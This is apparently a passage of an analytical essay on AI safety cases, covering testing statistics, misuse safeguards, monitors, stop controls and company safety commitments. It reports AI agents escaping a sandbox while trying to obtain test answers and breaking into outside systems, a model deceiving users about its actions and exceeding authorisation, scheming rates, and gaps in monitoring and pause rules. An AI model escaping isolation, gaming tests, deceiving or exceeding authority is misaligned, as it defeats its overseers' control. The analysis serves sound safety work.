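If each independent test has a probability p of ending in harm, the probability that n tests all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. A developer with 3,000 clean tests can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harm above about 0.1% per test. Under the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues, one catastrophic event in ten million years is too many. To show by testing alone that the rate is below that, with the same confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of realistic operation without a catastrophe. Any argument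 for a rate that low must depend heavily on something besides testing, such as knowledge of how the system works.

The comparison with aircraft is less exact than it looks, though. A thick wing spar makes an aircraft strong, but a reviewer relies on stress calculations and load tests to conclude that it is strong. A safety case likewise has to show that design decisions made the system safe. In aerospace, engineers can get much of this evidence from the design itself, because they can use physics to calculate what load a given spar will bear. *A Structured Approach* says that AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, instead of specifying them beforehand. A developer who removes weapons research from the training data has reason to expect a less dangerous model, but still has to test the model to find out what it can do. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, since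 they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

The objection is weaker for the systems around the model. Engineers design the monitor, the agent's passwords and the list of servers the agent can reach the same way they design other systems. A company that blocks outside servers before the first run, and checks that the block works, has a better argument for E2 than one that allows access to them and observes no harm in a hundred trials.

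### A case study from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want with a safety case sketched in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Two hazardous events come under this goal. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence under each goal.

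The weapons hazard gets a separate analysis. The first line of defence is to eliminate a hazard. This hazard comes from relevant science in the training data, and the data are too extensive for developers to remove all of that science. The developers therefore reduce the risk by training the model on human ratings of its answers. Since this method is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the model's greater tendency to flatter its users, which is a side effect of training on human ratings.

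Unlike a bare list of test scores, a record like this lets a reviewer see what each safeguard was for, which weakness led to the next one, and who accepted the remaining risk. But the sketch takes its evidence from published research on various methods and models, so it shows how such an argument is structured, not whether any particular system is safe. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In Cartwright's terms, this is evidence that the method worked there. A developer who relies on it for a different model also needs the other premises.

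The wording of the top goal is also a problem. "Does not lead to catastrophic impact" is a good requirement, because no catastrophe is acceptable, but as a claim it is an unconditional forecast that harm will not occur. Feakins and colleagues say that some risk will always remain. No evidence could support the claim unless the goal's definitions set a tolerable level of risk.

### Whether the criticism is fair

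Some of the AI papers concentrate on deployment. Feakins and colleagues quote Clymer and colleagues as saying that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and define safety over a deployment window. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge several exceptions. Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps over a system's whole life. A 2025 paper by Hilton and others at the UK's AI Security Institute covers steps during development and asks how far present training methods encourage deception. The charge that this literature gives the earlier stages too little space is well supported, but these papers fit less well with the stronger charge that it presents a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems at release.

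The stronger charge also rests on confusing the date of a decision with the date of the evidence for it. An aviation regulator decides at a particular moment whether an aircraft may carry passengers, but bases that decision on years of design records. A safety case about deployment can likewise draw on how the developers chose the training data or restricted the agent's access. Feakins and colleagues need to show that the AI papers leave such evidence out, and a stated focus on deployment decisions does not show this.

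They also object that Hilton and colleagues divide the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", which they think prevents a reviewer from judging the system as a whole. But their own sketch also separates development from deployment, so separation alone can't be the problem. Separate cases become dangerous when one relies on something that another no longer supports. Suppose engineers test the monitor on a model in March and the company trains the model further in May. A deployment case that cites the March tests depends on the extra training having changed nothing relevant, and somebody has to be responsible for checking that.

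The most ambitious argument from Feakins and colleagues is about why anyone should use safety cases for AI at all. Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justify the idea partly by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the AI versions leave out the methods that earned the record. They are right about arguments from the record. But a company might benefit from having to state its claims and assumptions even if no other industry had ever done so, and Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues could use that argument instead.

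### Safety cases or risk reports

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he does not expect companies to produce serious safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He thinks a company that failed to make a good case would very likely proceed anyway, and would be under pressure to make the case look as good as possible. He also expects that having to argue that a model is safe will affect researchers' judgment.

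Greenblatt would have companies publish a risk report instead. It would collect the significant evidence about catastrophic risk, including incidents, interviews with employees and cases where the evidence cannot rule out a danger. It would also cover whether the company had kept its safety commitments and how well they had worked. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it. The report would not have to state how large the risk is.

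Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much. Evidence about powerful AI is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the developer has to prove safety, but it can seem like permission to go ahead if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a weak safety case would lead anyone to act. He also thinks employees are more likely to look for signs of danger if their task is to report on risk.

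Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already share his concern. They think a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risks throughout development, so his complaint applies to safety cases as AI researchers have been writing them. They also take him to say that safety cases are not useful, but he suggests that developers should plausibly still try to write one and include it in the risk report for others to criticise.

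The reply describes how companies *should* write safety cases, whereas Greenblatt predicts how they *will* write them. In Jackson's terms, it gives an optative answer to an indicative objection. A better reply would show that companies under commercial pressure have produced honest safety cases, or name a regulator or other body that could make them do so. However, a risk report without any claims about the level of risk may turn into what the GSN standard calls "evidence without argument". Such a report would be a good source for C4, because it records whether staff followed the company's rules, but it would not by itself show whether the system is safe enough to run.

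Anthropic's first risk report is 104 pages long, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the report, finds some risks conspicuously missing. The commentary proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain each omission.

### The Nimrod safety case

Greenblatt's worry about people who set out to argue for safety has a well-known precedent. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft type not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years,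 and so writing the case became a matter of paperwork.

A safety case is nearly worthless as a forecast if the team would have written much the same thing about a dangerous aircraft. Suppose a reviewer thinks an aircraft is 90% likely to be safe. If the team would produce a favourable case for 95% of both safe and unsafe aircraft, a favourable case leaves the reviewer at 90%. If a more critical team would produce one for 95% of safe aircraft but only 20% of unsafe ones, its favourable case raises the figure to about 98%. The two cases might look identical, but the second is stronger evidence because the team was more willing to find the aircraft unsafe.

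The safety case also failed as a design tool. The review found that fuel could reach a hot pipe because of design changes made decades earlier. It concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed this danger and prevented the loss of XV230. Engineers could then have altered the aircraft or stopped using the system that heated the pipe. A team that takes safety for granted has no reason to look for statements in E that might be false, so it doesn't discover what it should change.

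Jackson's schema makes the logical mistake easy to see. If R, "the aircraft is safe", is already among the assumptions in E, then E and S entail R whatever S is, and the deduction is valid for any aircraft. GSN forbids loops in a diagram, but an author can still reason in a circle without noticing, by giving every hazard a low rating because the aircraft has always been safe.

Feakins and colleagues take the term "paper safety" from the review, where it describes safety cases that only confirm what their authors already believe. They say that paper safety is not the aim of the AI papers, which they credit with rigorous evaluation methods, but they think that neglecting the earlier stages of development could lead to it. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety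 cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. A new name would have done little to make the Nimrod safer, because people who were sure that the aircraft was safe could have written a short and reassuring list of risks.

### Plans in a taxonomy of claims

*A Structured Approach*, published in January 2026, sorts the claims in AI safety cases into three types: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. The types may overlap, and the paper describes them as ways of looking at a claim. A conditional such as C5 counts as a claim under the paper's definition, but the instruction "pause the run" does not.

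None of the three types is specifically for conditional claims. "Constraint-based" would be a natural name for a claim such as "the agent is safe if it has no internet access", where the condition limits how the company uses the system. An engineer can satisfy that condition in advance and then leave it alone. But the condition in C5 requires someone to be available to act at short notice each time the monitor raises a flag. Giving both claims the same label hides this difference.

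The paper's classification of arguments is more useful here. One of its five types, the causal or explanatory argument, is the kind C5 needs, because past records of pauses and harm can mislead. Its families of evidence include operational data, which can show how often staff have paused in time.

A plan can enter this scheme only as a claim that somebody will carry it out, or as a document offered as evidence. That is enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether C4 is true, but the managers also need to know who must make it true and what to do if it is false. The paper comes close to meeting this need when it describes software for building safety cases. The developer uses an early risk assessment to set out the claims and the evidence they will require, and adds test results later. So a claim is at first partly a list of work to be done, but the three claim types do not record when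 that changes.

Van Lamsweerde's categories would fill part of this gap. If C4 were labelled an expectation, a reviewer would know that it concerns people whose behaviour the software cannot enforce. The reviewer would then know to ask who has the authority to change the rota, as well as how the last drill went.

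## How AI developers justify their assumptions about safeguards

The safety arguments that researchers and AI companies have published since 2024 rely heavily on expectations about how people will behave. Some of these expectations concern customers or attackers, whose behavior the developer can only predict, while others concern the developer's own staff and executives, who choose their own actions. The published arguments have sometimes given better evidence about customers and attackers than about the developer.

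### Deployment assumptions in the 2024 framework

When Clymer and colleagues wrote their framework in March 2024, little rigorous work existed on how to justify the safety of advanced AI. In the framework's six steps, a developer describes the system and its proposed deployment, lists the outcomes to rule out, justifies assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and assesses the risk from the parts separately and together. The framework is part of the literature that Feakins and colleagues criticize for concentrating on deployment.

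The step on assumptions covers every claim that does not depend on how the AI systems behave, such as "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". Fine-tuning is further training, which a customer could use to weaken a model's safety training. The companies may have promised to follow the terms, but the developer cannot keep that promise for them, so in a safety case the claim is a prediction about what other people will do. A signed contract is some evidence for it, but checks on the data that customers submit would be better evidence and would also let the developer refuse a dangerous fine-tuning job.

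Another example is the claim that outsiders will not steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without meaningful help from AI. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by having outside auditors attack the developer's security. The claim is partly a prediction about thieves, but it also depends on the developer's plan to maintain its security. Security that withstands an attack in March may not withstand one in June if the developer has moved its security staff to other work.

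The framework addresses the developer's own conduct mainly in a later step, as a "response policy". In the paper's example, if developers observe a clear and competent attempt by an AI system to cause a catastrophe, they withdraw all their systems until evaluators approve the safety case again. The assumption that they will do so is about the developers, not the AI, so under the framework's own definition it is a deployment assumption that needs justifying.

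| Statement in the framework | Whose conduct it concerns | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms | Customers | Prediction about others |
| Outsiders will not steal the weights without help from AI | Thieves and the developer's security staff | Prediction about others that relies on a plan |
| After a clear attempt at catastrophe, developers will withdraw their systems | The developer | Plan |
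| Developers can quarantine AI systems that misbehave | The developer | Statement of what is possible |

The statement about quarantine means that developers can isolate a misbehaving system, but it is easy to mistake for a plan to do so. An author whose argument depends on isolation must add that somebody will isolate the system.

A calculation in the paper shows how much can depend on the response policy. Each attempt at catastrophe succeeds with probability s, ends with the developers catching it with probability c, or fails unnoticed. If developers withdraw everything after the first catch, and the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before they catch one is s / (s + c). With s at 1% and c at 49%, it is 2%. But the formula assumes that developers always carry out their policy. If they do so after only a share q of catches, and attempts otherwise continue, it becomes:

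```
chance of success before withdrawal = s / (s + q × c)

q = 100%:   1 / (1 + 49)    =   2%
q =  50%:   1 / (1 + 24.5)  ≈   4%
q =  10%:   1 / (1 + 4.9)   ≈  17%
```

An AI that fails unnoticed may do better next time, so Clymer and colleagues suggest correcting for this learning by letting the AI practise before anyone measures s and c. The formula has no similar correction for developers who hesitate to withdraw a product.

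### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed argument. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers that block harmful questions and answers, and bans suspicious users. It then has to show that, with these safeguards, the assistant increases expected harm by no more than a set amount.

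The evidence starts with a red team, people the developer pays to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each red team member takes to get useful answers to them. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds to the recorded time whenever the system would have banned someone. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

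The developer puts these times into an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the assistant adds:

```
risk   = attempts per year × damage per success × chance that an attempt succeeds
uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant
```

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying novices, so that more of them give up. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days. The developer estimates from the red team's results that getting past the safeguards adds another 30 days. Twenty novices a year make an attempt. Half of them would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 50, and 5% of those who finish succeed. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.1. If novices without any assistant would succeed 0.04 times a year, the uplift falls from 0.46 to 0.06 successes a year. The developer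 multiplies this uplift by the damage each success would do.

These claims are predictions about strangers, and the paper supports some of them carefully. To support the claim that the red team is at least as capable as the novices, the developer hires people with relevant credentials, pays them large sums for success, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a good result. Other claims, such as the claim that the set of requests is representative, rest on expert judgement alone. The paper calls its uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

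After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, and one of them may find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. The developer therefore keeps the red team working and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice the problem and one to fix it. If the red team takes ten weeks to find the jailbreak, a correction that takes the full month will come after the risk has crossed the threshold.

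The main claims are below, with M in place of the paper's C to keep them apart from the monitor example:

```
M0  The assistant does not raise risk above the threshold
 |
 +-- M1  It can raise risk that far through only one pathway
 |
 +-- M2  If safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its
 |    |  policies, risk through that pathway stays below the threshold
 |    |
 |    +-- M2.1  The developer will correct deployments within one month
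 |    +-- M2.2  Evaluations give a cautious forecast one month ahead
 |    +-- M2.3  The current forecast is below the threshold
 |
 +-- M3  Safeguards will stay in place or improve
```

The only evidence for M2.1 is a reference to the developer's policies. M3 also relies on the developer's commitments, and on a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A written policy, like the executive's order to pause runs, is weak evidence that people will comply.

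The argument also has a logical gap. M2 is conditional on the developer following its policies, and M2.1 repeats one of those policies, so M2.1 needs no evidence within M2. But to get from M2 to M0, the author has to show that both parts of M2's condition hold. M3 covers the safeguards, but no claim at that level covers the policies. A separate claim, "the developer will follow its policies", would close the gap, and the evidence about policies could support it.

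That evidence could include drills. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers run them before release, to be confident that they can deal with new weaknesses in time. Drills would show how quickly engineers can repair a classifier, but less about whether executives would restrict a profitable product in the fourth week, when the repair has failed. A record of who has the authority to restrict access, and when they have used it, would be more relevant to that question.

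### When isolation failed

The misuse case is hypothetical, but OpenAI had to revise a real assumption in the summer of 2026. Its agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw while trying to obtain the test answers, then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

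OpenAI assumed that agents in the test environment could not affect anything outside it. This is a prediction about a barrier, and it can be false even if everyone at the company follows every rule. It matters a great deal because, if agents cannot get out, a developer hardly needs to ask what they would do outside. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. By November, OpenAI had concluded it should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of software from other systems, as its only protection for highly capable models.

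OpenAI now tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is better evidence than the absence of known flaws, since a barrier that has held against weaker models may not hold against stronger ones. But the testing models have to be as capable as the models they stand in for and try as hard to break out. The same condition applies to the red team in the misuse case.

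The company also tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the old incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This supports a claim like C2, that the monitor flags unauthorised actions, but only for one incident, which the engineers already knew about when they expanded the system. The replay cannot show what staff would have done after the alert, although they would have had more than a day to act.

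Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters in August that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent" a repeat. This was an accurate statement of intention, since OpenAI had paused training and tightened its network controls, but it did not imply that the measures would be enough. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

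### What OpenAI's sentences commit it to

OpenAI's rules for responding to agent misbehavior dated from August. Help Net Security reports that under these rules the company "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Because this is a statement of intent, one late alert would not make it false, though a year of late alerts would make it hard to believe. The 30 minutes start when the software flags a concern, so the target does not limit how long an agent may misbehave before then.

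Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but the two limits together allow an hour between a concern and a pause. If an agent can do harm in 40 minutes, staff may meet both limits and still pause the activity too late to prevent it.

In the September incident, the monitor was faster than its target and the response was slower. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the times from OpenAI's own account:

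| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the agent's contact with the chatbot | About 15 minutes after it happened |
| A human reviewer starts work | 3 minutes later |
| OpenAI stops the run | After about two and a half hours |

Business Today's article on the safety checks mentions the 15 minutes and the three minutes but not the two and a half hours, so readers could easily take the incident as a success. In terms of the monitor example, C2 held for this agent. C4, the claim that staff will pause the run in time, failed if staff had classed the alert as a likely violation of a critical boundary. If they had classed it as less serious, the August rule did not yet require a pause, and the fault was in the classification.

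Mediafax's account gives some reason to suspect that classification was at fault. OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitor had rated some of them as less serious than it should have. In some cases, an agent's failure to find what it was looking for was also taken as a sign that it had not got out. This mistakenly treats a harmless result as proof that a safeguard worked. The result would also be harmless if staff ignored an agent and an expired password stopped it.

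OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The Indian Express notes that they do not extend to deployment. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is a recommendation and does not show that every current run has such documentation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi judged that the guidelines would put the field far ahead of where it stood if OpenAI fully implemented them.

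Some of the guidelines assign responsibility for a training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training should be accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, with consequences in their performance reviews. The misuse case needs something like this under M2.1. A manager whose pay depends partly on the response has a reason to make sure it happens, but perhaps also a reason to make a slow response sound better than it was.

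In November, OpenAI said it trains and tests models in isolated environments, then lets employees use them, then releases them. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model, it may have access to the wider internet, internal messages and code, so the company relies more on the model's alignment, along with real-time monitoring and other protections, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case for the second stage therefore cannot reuse the evidence from the first, because tests of isolation do not show how a model will behave once it has this access.

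Predictions about alignment are also harder to support. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed". This is compatible with staged reviews, but makes it important that a review can end in refusal. In one good example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was more often deceptive about what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a flawed product, but not whether it would hold back a dangerous one that customers liked.

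OpenAI's post is less definite about who makes these decisions. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear which ones will be.

### From a prediction about staff to a prediction about a mechanism

The September guidelines include a rule that removes one human step. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. An engineer who sleeps through the alert then no longer matters, because the software pauses the run without her. In place of C4, the safety case needs a claim about a timer and a stop control:

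| | Staff pause the run | Software pauses the run |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Drills and responses to real alerts | Repeated tests of the timer and the stop control |
| Typical failure | The engineer sleeps, doubts the alert or waits for permission | The alert has the wrong priority, or the job runs outside the system |
| What people still have to do | Respond each time | Install the mechanism, keep it on and leave the limits alone |

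A company might manage 20 realistic staff drills a year, but it can trigger a software stop control a thousand times in a day. If all thousand tests succeed, the failure rate under the tested conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The software's results also aren't affected by fatigue or reluctance to interrupt a run, as a person's might be.

However, on 20 September a reviewer started work three minutes after the alert. If starting a review counts as acknowledging the alert, the automatic pause would not have triggered, and the run would have continued for as long as it did. The rule covers an engineer who does not respond, but not one who responds and takes too long to decide, which is closer to what happened. A rule that automatically paused the run unless a reviewer cleared it within 30 minutes would cover both cases.

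OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, goes further. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identifier, and that the software producing the model's output checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI put the control in this software because researchers change the code of individual jobs too often for that code to hold a critical protection. The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, says the monitor can give the order itself. If it had done so when it detected the September agent, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes of the contact.

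The 35 seconds begin when the order to stop is given. If people spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding whether to stop, a faster stop control would have saved little time unless the monitor was also allowed to decide. If they spent the time shutting down scattered jobs, Control Room would have saved nearly all of it. A safety case that cites the 35-second figure should therefore include who gives the order and how long that takes.

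When Control Room is unavailable, it also denies all requests for output, whereas an absent engineer on a rota leaves the agent running. But a fault can halt research, which gives people a motive to work around the system. OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside it. Automation has thus replaced a prediction about what an engineer will do at night with a prediction about whether the company will tolerate the interruptions. The company can at least make that decision calmly and in advance.

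*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, states the general point as "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". It gives a first-hand account of a coding agent that twice broke a written rule in capitals. The comparison slightly overstates how binding code is, since the people who write a hook can also remove it. C5, the claim that a timely pause prevents harm, needs the same support whether a person or a program orders the pause.

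For OpenAI's safeguards as of November, the division between evidence, promises and assumptions looks roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Evidence | Promise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Attempts by the strongest models to break out | Frontier training has no live internet access | The models' attempts include what a future agent would try |
| Monitoring | The replay, and the prompt alert in September | An alert within 30 minutes, as an aim | Future misbehaviour is as visible as past misbehaviour |
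| Stopping a job | A stated maximum of 35 seconds | Staff or the monitor will give the order | Stopping output is enough to prevent harm |
| Staged review | The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | A review before each stage | Reviewers will refuse when refusal is expensive |

OpenAI is partly testing the assumption about monitoring by measuring how reliably a monitor can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions. This amounts to checking a support factor. Most of the other evidence comes from the company, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the nonprofit METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

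### If-then commitments

OpenAI paused in August partly because of a promise it had made before the incident. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such promises, calls them if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Once a model has a given dangerous capability, stated measures to reduce the risk "must be in place", and the developer delays working on or releasing the model if it needs time to prepare them.

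His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This capability is the "tripwire". If a model has it, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

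An if-then commitment states a duty, since it says that mitigations "must be in place", although it resembles a conditional prediction. It reduces risk only if the developer's tests detect the capability, the developer does what it promised, and the mitigations work. The first and third conditions are predictions about tests and safeguards, while the second is the developer's plan. Karnofsky suitably qualifies his own claim, writing that the commitment would reduce the risk if developers define it well and adhere to it.

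The duty not to deploy makes it possible to keep the promise. A developer can guarantee that it won't release a model, because that is its own decision. It can't guarantee that it will find a defence against jailbreaks, so a promise to have one would be like the shark tackle on Anscombe's shopping list, which the shopper may not be able to buy.

The form also helps people who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, because they can still agree on what to do if one does. But nobody may learn for years whether the commitment is worth anything. A company whose models never reach the tripwire has not broken its promise, but it has not shown that it would keep it. Bunge marked the rows for such cases with a question mark.

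OpenAI came close to meeting the "if" condition in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development for models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. It extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and kept many Astra jobs on hold until they could move to safer environments. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the August slowdown as consistent with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety. The slowdown is better evidence that OpenAI will keep this commitment than any number of years in which the condition isn't met. However, it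 is only one occasion, and the Hugging Face incident had just given the company another strong reason to slow down.

The wording of OpenAI's framework leaves the company considerable discretion. Readers take "We do not deploy" as a promise, although it is phrased as a description. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements, subject to conditions, if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. To predict whether OpenAI will keep to a requirement, a reviewer therefore also has to predict what its competitors will do.

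### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic made a similar change to its own commitment. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the early company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and allowed for later revision. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its new policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

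Under the old pledge, anyone who knew that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate could infer that it would pause if it kept its word. Under the new policy, they would also have to know how large Anthropic's lead was. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, noted in an essay of 30 November, quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the policy will rarely require a pause.

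Anthropic changed its plan before anyone had reached the point of keeping or breaking the old pledge, so the revision did not show that the pledge was a false prediction. Any safety case that relied on the old plan still needed correcting. One can defend the change by arguing that a weak promise a company will keep is better evidence than a strong one it will abandon under pressure. But anyone who argues this concedes that outsiders had been wrong to rely on the strong promise.

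In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei did not cite a specific incident as the reason. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors.

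| | Condition | What Anthropic does | Who can check the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pledge | Safeguards are inadequate | Pauses | Outsiders, if the policy defines "adequate" |
| February 2026 policy | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Does not commit to a pause | Outsiders, in part, by comparing models |
| November delay | Anthropic is not satisfied by January | Extends the delay | Anthropic |

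Anthropic's policy gave no trigger for the delay, so the company seems to have done more than it had promised. This is some evidence of how its executives behave when nothing forces them to act, and the company gave up time that Amodei called substantial. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could check it, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic had told investors in October, in its stock market listing document, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

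Amodei made a broader commitment in passing when he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition of this if-then commitment is a belief. Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability, which an outside tester can look for, but only Anthropic's leaders can say what they believe, and they would be under great commercial pressure not to conclude that AI can't be built safely.

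The condition on the January date has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Exame describes the targets in Anthropic's public safety roadmap as open to revision, with updates on progress. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied, but not whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had fallen. To tell, they would need Anthropic to have published beforehand which results would make it wait longer.

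## Testing a claim that is partly a plan

Some results a company could name in advance depend on how its own staff behave. Testing the software alone cannot show whether a monitor and a pause will prevent harm, and neither can an executive's order. The company has to test each step separately, then work out what the results imply together.

### Three steps and a product

Consider only the unauthorised actions that would cause harm if nobody intervened. In this invented example, the monitor flags 95% of them, staff pause the run in time after 90% of those flags, and a timely pause prevents the harm 98% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is the product:

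```
0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98  ≈  0.84
0.95 × 1.00 × 0.98  ≈  0.93   (if staff are certain to pause)
```

| What happens | Out of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses the action | 50 |
| The monitor flags it, but staff don't pause in time | 95 |
| Staff pause in time, but harm follows anyway | 17 |
| The pause prevents the harm | 838 |

If an author takes the executive's order as proof that staff will pause the run, they will predict 69 harmful outcomes, but 162 will occur. The human step accounts for more of the harm than the other two steps combined.

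The product is exact if each figure describes the cases that got through the previous step. The 90%, for example, has to be the share of flags from the previous step that lead to a timely pause. In practice, separate teams test the monitor, run drills and try out the pause control. Multiplying their results assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

A common cause of failure breaks this assumption. Suppose a network fault delays flags, cuts off the phones of on-call staff and slows the pause control. Faults coincide with 10% of the harmful actions, and during a fault the three figures fall to 50%, 30% and 50%. The safeguard then prevents 76% of the harm overall. If the teams tested only on ordinary days, they would forecast 84%, which is too high. If they averaged each figure over ordinary days and faults and then multiplied, they would get 71%. This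 is too low because a fault often causes several failures in the same response, so fewer responses fail than if the failures were independent.

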